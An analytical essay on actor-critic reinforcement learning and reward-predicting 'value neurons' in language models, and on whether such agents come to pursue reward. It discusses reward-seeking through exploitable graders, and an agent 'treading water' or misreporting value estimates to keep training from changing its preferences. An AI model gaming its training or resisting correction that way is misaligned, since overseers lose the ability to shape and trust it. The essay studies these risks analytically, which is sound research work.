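Removing a very large activation can disturb everything else in the layer, because the model divides the hidden state by its overall size (the root mean square) before each computation. If one of the 3,584 coordinates is 100 and the rest are 1, the root mean square is 1.95. Setting the large coordinate to zero lowers this to 1, so all the others enter the next computation almost twice as strong as usual. Accuracy could collapse this way even if the coordinate had nothing to do with reward.

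Some of the controls count against this explanation. In layer 2, removing coordinates known for extreme activations changed MATH500 accuracy by less than a point. Removing "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between hidden states, lowered it by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. The next-token probe also selected almost entirely different coordinates, whereas the two sets should have overlapped if every probe picked the largest ones. But the tests of extreme activations and rogue dimensions covered only layer 2, and the largest drops in accuracy were in layers 3 and 5.

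Even without this confound, zeroing a coordinate removes its contribution to everything downstream, so the tests can't distinguish a policy that uses a reward estimate from one that shares detectors with the probe, as with the saw detector in CoinRun. Raising and lowering the predicted value by small amounts would be more informative, and Xu and colleagues suggest this kind of steering as a next step.

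### Neurons that follow surprises

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond when the chance of success changes. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct completions estimates the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next is the prediction error. In the earlier example, the prediction error would be +0.25 for the substitution and −0.65 for the lost minus sign.

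A second probe learned to predict these errors from activations averaged over each paragraph. Pruning again left a small set of coordinates that predicted about as well as the full set. Xu and colleagues call these coordinates *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that signal errors in reward prediction. In their examples, the activity of coordinate 1517 in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

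These examples are clearer than the overall result. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors was 0.28 (1 would be perfect) for paragraphs where the chance of success changed by more than 0.3. It fell to 0.15 when paragraphs with changes down to 0.1 were included.

Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of a larger model changed the timing of coordinate 1517's peaks and dips, while zeroing a random 20% had little effect on it. Xu and colleagues read this as evidence that the two groups work together. An edit that large could disturb many other signals, especially if it includes the coordinates with the largest activations.

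The comparison with dopamine is also looser than the name suggests. PPO uses prediction errors to change the policy's weights, and neuroscientists think dopamine plays a similar part in learning, but the language model's weights don't change while it writes. Xu and colleagues present the names as an analogy and don't claim a biological match.

### Did a critic ever train these models?

If a value loss had shaped these models' weights, their value neurons could be left over from critic training. The models Xu and colleagues studied have different histories:

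| Model | Training | Did a value loss reach its weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Pretraining on text | No |
| Qwen-2.5-7B and 14B SimpleRL-Zoo | Reinforcement learning on maths, apparently with GRPO | No, if it was GRPO |
| Qwen2.5-7B-PPO-Zero | PPO on maths | Probably not, since language-model critics are usually separate |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Human-preference training without a critic | No |
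| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Several methods, including PPO | Unclear |
| Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-0.8B | Pretraining and further tuning | Unclear |

Xu and colleagues say that the SimpleRL-Zoo models learned from verifiable rewards but don't name the algorithm. The removal tests used the 7-billion-parameter model. If it was trained with GRPO, its reward-predictive features arose without any critic. The Llama model also has value neurons, and its developers tuned it with a method that directly raises the probability of preferred answers, without a value function. So reward can become decodable from a policy without a shared critic.

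### Pretraining or reinforcement learning?

To find out whether reinforcement learning creates the value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained probes on the base model Qwen-2.5-7B and on two models they describe as derived from it. They then measured how far the selected coordinates overlapped in layers 2 to 4. Converted into the approximate share of selected coordinates that two models have in common, the results are:

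| Share of coordinates selected | Expected by chance | Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | Base and PPO-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 84% | 83% | 81% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 58% | 53% |
| 1% | 1% | 44% | 45% | 38% |

This suggests that much of the pattern comes from pretraining. The two trained models resemble each other slightly less than they resemble the base model, as one would expect if each had drifted separately from a common starting point. If reinforcement learning had created a new set of value neurons, the trained models should be more like each other than like the base model.

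The table would be much easier to interpret if it included the overlap between two probes trained on the *same* model with different sampled answers. If that overlap is also about 45%, reinforcement learning hardly moved the value neurons, but if it is 90%, reinforcement learning replaced about half of them. Large activations could also raise the overlap in the table, because fine-tuning might leave them in the same coordinates and the probes might select them for their size.

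It is also unclear which model PPO-Zero was trained from. Featherless, which hosts it, lists the starting model as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining, on its page *Qwen2.5 7B PPO Zero*. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), whose project appears to have released PPO-Zero, also started their training from that model. If this is right, the overlap persisted through the extra pretraining as well as PPO, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

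Other evidence points to pretraining. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, few of which are active at once, they found features that closely matched prediction errors. Altering these features changed the model's behaviour. The model had learned only to predict the next token, and the rewards in the prompt never changed its weights.

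It isn't surprising that predicting text produces such features, because texts contain exam solutions, failed proofs and people noticing their own mistakes. A model that can detect whether an argument is going well will predict the next sentence better. This seems a better explanation than the soft-optimal identity, which Xu and colleagues use as motivation, because state value cancels out of the soft-optimal policy's action probabilities.

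Reinforcement learning still changes what a probe can decode. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model as it was trained with a variant of GRPO. Human-rated difficulty remained about as decodable as before, while difficulty estimated from language models' results became harder to decode in most layers. At comparable points in training, the model also did better on the test when human-rated difficulty was easier to decode. This correlation doesn't show that the model was using that information.

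Long reasoning also makes success harder to predict from a hidden state. For GPT-OSS-20B with heavy reasoning, linear probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.64 at predicting success before the answer began. Nonlinear probes reached 0.76, but did worse than linear ones at predicting the exact success rate. Some of the information about success may be encoded nonlinearly, and some may not exist until the model has done the reasoning.

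### Why predicting success is weaker than pursuing reward

A model can predict its own success without using the prediction, and can use the prediction without pursuing reward, as with the waiter and his tips. The value neurons are mostly evidence that the model makes the prediction. Suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra, which works 80% of the time, or by guessing from small cases, which works 30% of the time. A policy that pursues reward has to choose algebra because it predicts a higher chance of success with algebra. The value probe gives a single number for the question, say 0.7, before the model has chosen a method, rather than one for each method. The prediction error for a paragraph is available only after the model has written it. That error could influence whether the model goes back and corrects itself, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

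One experiment used predicted reward to choose between continuations. At the end of each paragraph, an outside program sampled four continuations, scored them with the dopamine probe and kept the highest-scoring one. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking one of the four at random. The program compared the options, much as in tree searches that use a critic. The gain shows that the reward information is good enough to guide choices, but it does not show whether the model uses it that way by itself.

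The reward in these experiments was also always 1 for a correct answer, so a feature that predicts reward could equally be one that predicts correctness. A faulty grader that accepted certain wrong answers would distinguish the two. If the model's internal estimate matched the grader's scores rather than correctness, and raising the estimate for one option made the model choose it more often, that would be much stronger evidence that the model pursues reward. Xu and colleagues mention reward seeking only as a hypothesis that needs direct testing.

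## What do shared and separate networks imply about what an agent wants?

A shared torso gives the policy access to information about reward, but that doesn't settle whether the agent is more likely to act in order to get reward. AI alignment researchers have argued about this question since 2022, mostly without distinguishing the actor from the critic, and several of their arguments change once we make that distinction.

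### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward shapes what a network computes but does not necessarily become the network's goal. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. This definition is about the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward anywhere. The argument applies to agents that learn from policy gradients without a model of the environment, including those trained with PPO.

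Turner's example is an agent whose trainer presses a button whenever the agent puts trash in a can. Each press updates the agent's network, which is processing trash, cans and arm movements at the time, so the updates strengthen rules like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". Suppose the agent later learns that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button to cause more of them, because no earlier update strengthened a decision made to get the button pressed.

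Turner argues that when training selects for high reward, it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Turner makes this point in reply to the common objection that selecting for high reward should produce agents that aim for it.

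The reply works only while reward and the task coincide. Suppose a program grades coding tasks and on 5% of them also accepts a trick that doesn't solve the problem. When a policy can't solve one of those tasks, it can still collect reward if it aims at the grader's approval, but not if it aims to solve the problem. One commenter on the essay expected that, in systems with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions by expected reward would tend to outperform trying to complete the task. This argument applies even to agents without a critic.

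Turner describes how an agent could become motivated by reward. When someone eats pizza, the thought that it will be rewarding may be active just as they decide to take a bite. Learning could then connect the two, so that expecting reward becomes a reason to act. Turner thinks this is only one of many directions learning could take. In a shared network, however, the value loss trains the layers that feed the policy to predict reward.

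### "The model never sees the reward"

Sam Ringer's post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates Turner's point in terms of selection. Ringer compares training a model to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only those that do. The descendants sit on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. Ringer thinks this describes training better than the usual picture of a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. A program scores the model's actions after an episode and changes the weights, but the model never receives the score.

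In the comments, Ringer added that PPO is no exception, because the advantages affect only the update and the policy still receives nothing but observations. Another commenter replied that actors and critics often share weights, so the actor gets all the information about reward that it needs. Written out, the reply is:

1. Actors and critics often share weights.
2. The critic's loss depends on reward, and its gradient changes the shared weights.
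3. The shared weights therefore come to contain information about reward.
4. The actor uses those weights to choose actions, so the information is available to it.
5. The actor therefore has all the information about reward that it needs.

The commenter stops there. To show that the agent wants reward, the argument would need another step:

6. The actor therefore chooses actions in order to get reward.

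The first four statements hold for a typical shared PPO agent. The fifth depends on whether the actor needs the information to play well or to pursue reward. Sharing isn't necessary for playing well, since the advantages also carry information about reward and train the actor in both layouts. To pursue reward, the actor usually needs more than a single prediction for the current screen, because that prediction is the same for every action.

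Even if the fifth statement is true, the sixth doesn't follow. A waiter who can tell which tables tip well could use that knowledge to pursue tips, but he may still go wherever the glasses are empty.

Ringer's own conclusion is also too strong. Ringer treats it as obvious that a learned goal will never be "get more reward", because the model doesn't see the reward. But an agent can aim at something that is never among its inputs. A person who has read about evolution could try to have as many descendants as possible, and a language model trained on text about reinforcement learning could represent its own reward and try to increase it. Ringer does allow that training could favour a model that optimizes some internal measure closely correlated with reward. A critic's prediction is an obvious candidate.

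### Information can enter as a belief or as a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) studies *mesa-optimizers*, trained models that themselves search for plans that score well on some objective. Longer and more varied training pushes such a model to take in more information about the training objective. The model's own objective may come to match the training objective, which the paper calls internalization, or the information may become part of the model's picture of the world while its own objective stays different, which the paper calls modelling. In the second case, the model could use that information to pursue its own goal, for example by performing well so that training leaves that goal unchanged.

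The value loss doesn't determine whether an agent wants return. It measures only how accurate the predictions are, and an agent can predict return equally well whether or not it wants it. Training on the value loss alone therefore produces something closer to a belief. The policy term would have to turn that belief into a reason for acting, which it does only if actions that depend on the prediction lead to more return than the critic predicted.

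Most game agents may not be mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban agent is a borderline case because its plans compete, but it doesn't compare them by reward.

### Why a shared critic could make reward-seeking cheap to learn

The best argument that sharing matters is that the critic's value loss trains the shared torso to predict reward at every update. This would answer Turner's own question of why an early agent would think "putting trash away leads to reward" any more than "putting trash away leads to the wall being blue". Both are true in a room with blue walls, but no loss trains the torso to predict the colour of the wall.

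Gradient descent makes small changes to the network it already has, so a shared critic affects which models training can easily reach. A commenter on Ringer's post doubted that reinforcement learning would select for a model with a reward-like goal merely because that model would score well, since there may be no path to it through similar models that also score well. Without a shared critic, the policy gradient would have to build an estimate of reward and also connect it to the actions. A shared critic already puts that estimate in the last layer of features, so connecting it takes only a change in the policy head's weights, which are few compared with the torso's. Turner makes a similar point about learning in general, using the example of an animal that can more easily learn to run from bears because it already runs from wolves.

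An estimate of return is also useful in more situations than a saw detector. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because widely applicable patterns get reinforced in more situations. The argument is about reward-seeking in general and doesn't rely on a critic, but a shared critic would already provide a quantity that applies this widely.

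We can check what the policy gradient would do with such a quantity. Suppose one feature equals the critic's estimate $\hat V(s)$, and let $w$ be its weight in the logit gap between right and left. The average policy update changes this weight in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\pi_R(s)\,\pi_L(s)\,\big(Q_R(s)-Q_L(s)\big)\,\hat V(s)\right]$$

Say that on half the screens the estimate is 0.9 and right is better by 0.2, while on the other half it is 0.3 and left is better by 0.2. If the policy still picks each action half the time, the expression equals

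$$\tfrac12(0.25 \times 0.2 \times 0.9) - \tfrac12(0.25 \times 0.2 \times 0.3) = 0.015$$

The weight grows, so the policy moves right more often when the estimated reward is high. If the estimate had been 0.6 on every screen, the two halves would have cancelled out.

So the connection is easy to form, but it doesn't make the policy pursue reward. The policy has learned to treat a high estimate as a cue that right is the better move, much as it might use the colour of the sky. On a new screen with a high estimate and a pit on the right, the estimate would push it towards the pit.

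A policy with memory, such as a recurrent one, could do better by comparing the critic's current estimate with earlier ones. Some bacteria find food in a similar way, without knowing which direction it lies in. They swim, compare the concentration of food now with that of a moment ago, and change direction more often when it has fallen. If a step to the right raised the critic's estimate from 0.60 to 0.75, the policy would keep going, and if the estimate dropped to 0.50, it would turn back. It would move towards higher predicted reward without rating any action in advance. A language model could likewise try an approach for a paragraph and abandon it if its estimate of success falls.

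This seems the most plausible way for a state value to become something an agent pursues. A shared torso would make it easy to learn, since the policy would only need to remember the previous prediction and compare it with the current one. An agent that had learned this should reverse when the prediction falls. The CoinRun agents that walked through the permeable wall kept going as their critic's prediction fell, so they evidently had not learned to follow it there.

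### What weakens the case

An actor can also have a ready-made value estimate without sharing a network with the critic. Garcin and colleagues found that separate actors and critics specialize, but on Procgen the separate actor still had more value information than the shared network. Language models that probably never had a critic have value neurons too. If an actor can get the estimate from its observations or from pretraining, sharing saves less work than the argument assumes. Sharing still has one advantage, which is that a linear value head guarantees that the critic's estimate is available to the policy head in the features they share.

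The estimate also competes with features that are just as easy to connect to the policy but are usually better guides to action, such as a saw detector. Turner expects an agent to develop computations about reward only after it has learned to care about other things, and expects reward to remain a secondary motive. This may be right for ordinary games, but it is less convincing for an agent that trains on thousands of different tasks, where each task-specific feature helps only occasionally. Turner acknowledges that a broad curriculum could strengthen reward-based thinking.

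Predicted reward can differ from actual reward. A policy that pursued the CoinRun critic's estimates would have gone to the end wall and ignored the coin. It would have been pursuing predicted reward, but it would not have met Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. An agent that pursues a critic's estimates can meet that definition only if the critic has also learned that the agent can get reward without doing the task, which is unlikely if that never happened in training.

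### Do the actor and the critic have the same goals?

In an exchange under Richard Ngo's short-form posts on the forum LessWrong, participants discuss a more sophisticated agent that likes dogs and wants to keep liking them through further training. One participant suggests that it could "tread water" by seeing dogs about as often as its value head expects, rather than seeking out huge numbers of them. Its advantages would then stay near zero, and training would not change its preferences.

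The answer is that this depends on whether the actor and the critic want the same thing:

- **Two separate models:** The critic will probably recognize treading water as worse than the alternatives and give it a negative advantage.
- **Two copies of one model:** The critic's response depends on whether its goals are *indexical*, i.e. refer to the copy that has them. "I want to see dogs" gives the two copies different goals, whereas "I want there to be happy dogs" gives them the same one. It also depends on how easily they can coordinate.
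- **Two heads on shared activations:** We might treat the predictions and the actions as two kinds of output from one agent. That agent could then use its predictions to influence its own training.

When the actor and critic are separate models, the agent's plan is undermined by occasional exploration rather than by a critic with different goals. PPO's critic predicts the return under the current policy, not the best one. Suppose the agent treads water 90% of the time for a return of 0.5 and seeks dogs 10% of the time for a return of 1. An accurate critic predicts 0.55, so treading water has an advantage of −0.05 and seeking dogs has one of +0.45. Training will gradually move the agent towards dogs. But if the agent *always* treads water, an accurate critic predicts 0.5 and every advantage is zero, so the policy doesn't change.

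The worry about shared heads also looks weaker in PPO than it sounds. If the network misreported the value of a state to protect its habit of treading water, the average policy gradient at that state would stay the same. But PPO's advantage estimates usually include the critic's predictions for later states, so a network that overrated the states reached by treading water could raise the estimated advantage of doing so. The value loss would push those predictions back towards the real returns at every update. To keep resisting this, the network would need detailed knowledge of the training process and considerable control over its own outputs, which an ordinary game agent presumably lacks.

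Talking about the critic's "goals" may be misleading. A separate PPO critic's value estimates can conflict with the actor's behavior, as they did in CoinRun, without the critic having a goal of its own. It makes more sense to ask about the critic's goals when the critic is a capable language model that might have preferences from earlier training.

### Are human values a critic's predictions?

In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Seth Herd proposes that an agent's values reside in its critic, at least in people. In the brain, the basal ganglia act roughly like an actor, and the dopamine system like a critic. If an experimenter switches on a light three seconds before feeding a hungry mouse, the mouse's dopamine response gradually moves from the food to the light. Herd suggests that the same mechanism applies to abstract ideas, so that when someone values freedom, their concept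 of freedom triggers a dopamine response. "Value" then means almost what it means in reinforcement learning, an estimate of discounted future reward.

Herd wants to use this for alignment. If a critic governed a system's behaviour, engineers could prompt the system to think about a concept such as human flourishing and raise the value the critic assigns to it. This would be easier than working out the combined effect of all the actor's habits. Herd acknowledges the obvious problem that a system that gets a reward signal just from thinking about freedom has no need to do anything. Herd thinks a critic could learn to distinguish imagining an outcome from having a plan that would achieve it.

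A commenter objected that heroin would strongly excite most people's reward systems, but most people don't prefer it. On this view, people avoid heroin because of habits that their critic helped train over a lifetime, and those habits now conflict with how the critic would respond if they tried the drug. Extracting only the reward circuitry from a person's brain would therefore miss part of what they value, because that part is in the actor.

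Herd replied that people avoid heroin largely because they foresee what addiction would do to their lives, and the critic assigns that future a very low value. Habits can run without the critic, but when we imagine an outcome before acting, the critic estimates how good it is. Herd also expected the critic to update faster than the actor after someone became addicted.

The two sides partly mean different things by the critic. Heroin's effect on someone who takes it is part of the *reward*, while the critic is a learned prediction that may be low for someone who has only heard about the drug. The example is therefore a stronger objection to identifying values with whatever would produce reward than to identifying them with present predictions. It still shows that an actor can keep an old disposition after the critic has changed its estimate.

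For artificial agents, the important part of Herd's reply is the condition that someone imagines an outcome before acting. In a standard PPO agent, editing the critic's estimate of human flourishing would change behaviour only through later training, or by accidentally disturbing a torso the critic shares with the policy.

### Agents that consult a critic while acting

Herd's picture is a much better fit for agents that search. In AlphaZero and MuZero, an error in the predicted values can immediately change the chosen move. In the comments on his post, Ringer was willing to say that MuZero's search "wants" plans that score highly according to its value function. He distinguished this from wanting plans that actually earn reward. The two kinds of plan can differ whenever MuZero's predictions are wrong.

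Ringer also mentioned Decision Transformers, which receive a desired return as an input and produce actions that fit it. A user can ask for a low return as easily as a high one, so having reward in the input doesn't make reward the model's goal either.

Whether the program uses the critic's predictions to choose actions therefore matters much more than whether the actor and critic share layers. A planner can pursue predicted reward even if its critic is completely separate, and a PPO agent with shared layers may act without using its own prediction. Still, a network might have learned to use its estimates internally, as the chemotaxis example suggests. We couldn't tell that from a diagram of its architecture, so we would need to test its behaviour.

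### Testing for goals by spoiling the reward

Psychologists have such a test for animals. A rat that presses a lever for sugar may do so because it expects sugar and wants it, or because earlier sugar left it with a habit of pressing. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used *outcome devaluation* to distinguish these explanations. They trained rats to press the lever, then gave them sugar away from the lever, followed by an injection that caused nausea, so that the rats came to dislike the sugar. When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it produced no sugar, so they couldn't learn there that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Rats with moderate training pressed less, which indicates that they had been pressing for the sugar. In related experiments, rats with much longer training kept pressing, and Dickinson classed this behaviour as habit.

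*Reward, Motivation, and Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Balleine, 2002) discusses why simple reinforcement learning models have difficulty explaining evidence like this. A plain actor stores how strongly to favour each action in each situation, but not which outcome the action brings, so spoiling the outcome can't affect the animal's choice until it has tried the action again.

Suppose we run the test on an agent at a fork in a maze. Left leads to a room with a cherry worth 1, and right leads to a room with an apple worth 0.6. After training, a PPO agent goes left 90% of the time. We then place it directly in the cherry room, where the cherry now gives no reward, and train only on the value loss until the critic predicts 0 there. Then we return the agent to the fork and record its choice without further training. As a control, we repeat the experiment from the start with a worthless apple.

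In a shared network, the value loss can disturb the policy during the middle stage. For example, suppose the linear torso from before starts as the identity matrix, and the observation is $(0.6, 0.6)$ at the fork, $(1,0)$ in the cherry room and $(0,1)$ in the apple room. A value head of $(1, 0.6)$ then predicts 1 for the cherry room, 0.6 for the apple room and 0.96 at the fork, which are all correct for this policy if we ignore discounting. Suppose also that the logit gap in favour of left is 3.66 times the first feature, which gives the required 90% probability of going left at the fork.

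If we keep both heads fixed and train the torso until the cherry room's value is 0, the features at the fork change from $(0.6, 0.6)$ to about $(0.16, 0.34)$, and the probability of going left falls to 64%. If we devalue the apple instead, the features become about $(0.34, 0.44)$, and the probability falls to 77%. The table compares this agent with other designs. We assume the last two always take the option with the higher estimate.

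| Agent | Goes left before | Cherry devalued | Apple devalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, separate networks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| PPO, shared torso, only the value head learns | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| PPO, shared torso, the value loss trains the torso | 90% | 64% | 77% |
| Stored action values, one number per action | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Search that looks ahead to both rooms | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The third agent would pass a test that devalued only the cherry, since it turns away from the cherry when the cherry is devalued. But it also turns away from the cherry when the *apple* is devalued, which an agent that cared about the outcomes would have no reason to do. The value loss has weakened a feature that favoured going left. An experiment on shared networks therefore needs the second devaluation, or it could mistake interference from the value loss for motivation.

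The agent with stored action values also fails the devaluation test, even though it consults its estimates whenever it acts. Its estimate for going left at the fork is still 1, because the training in the cherry room never updated it. The search succeeds because it looks far enough ahead to reach the room whose value has changed. If the room were ten steps away and the search looked only one step ahead, it would use an outdated value for the corridor and go left as before. Predicted reward can guide an agent's choice if the agent simply consults a critic, but to pass the test the agent must connect the choice with its outcome.

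A negative result can also mislead. Suppose an actor with its own network had learned an internal estimate of what each room is worth and chose by it. Retraining the critic would leave that estimate unchanged, so the actor would still go left. The rats in the original experiments tasted the spoiled sugar themselves. A fair test of a separate actor must likewise expose the actor to the change, for example by letting a recurrent policy visit the cherry room and observe the missing reward earlier in the same episode.

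A language model can learn from text that what earns reward has changed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worry that a model can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, like a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. They measure reward-seeking with a method they call Contrastive SDF. SDF usually stands for synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers train a model on invented documents so that it comes to believe their contents. This can change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without rewarding any action, as a devaluation test requires.

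Such a test could also examine the effect of sharing. Researchers could train two language models in the same way, except that one has a value head on the policy's torso and the other has a separate critic. They could then teach both models that graders have stopped rewarding a habit both had learned, such as checking each answer twice. If both models dropped the habit even where users still wanted it, that would suggest they had kept it for reward. If both had learned about the change equally well but the model with the shared torso dropped the habit much more readily, the value loss would be a likely reason.
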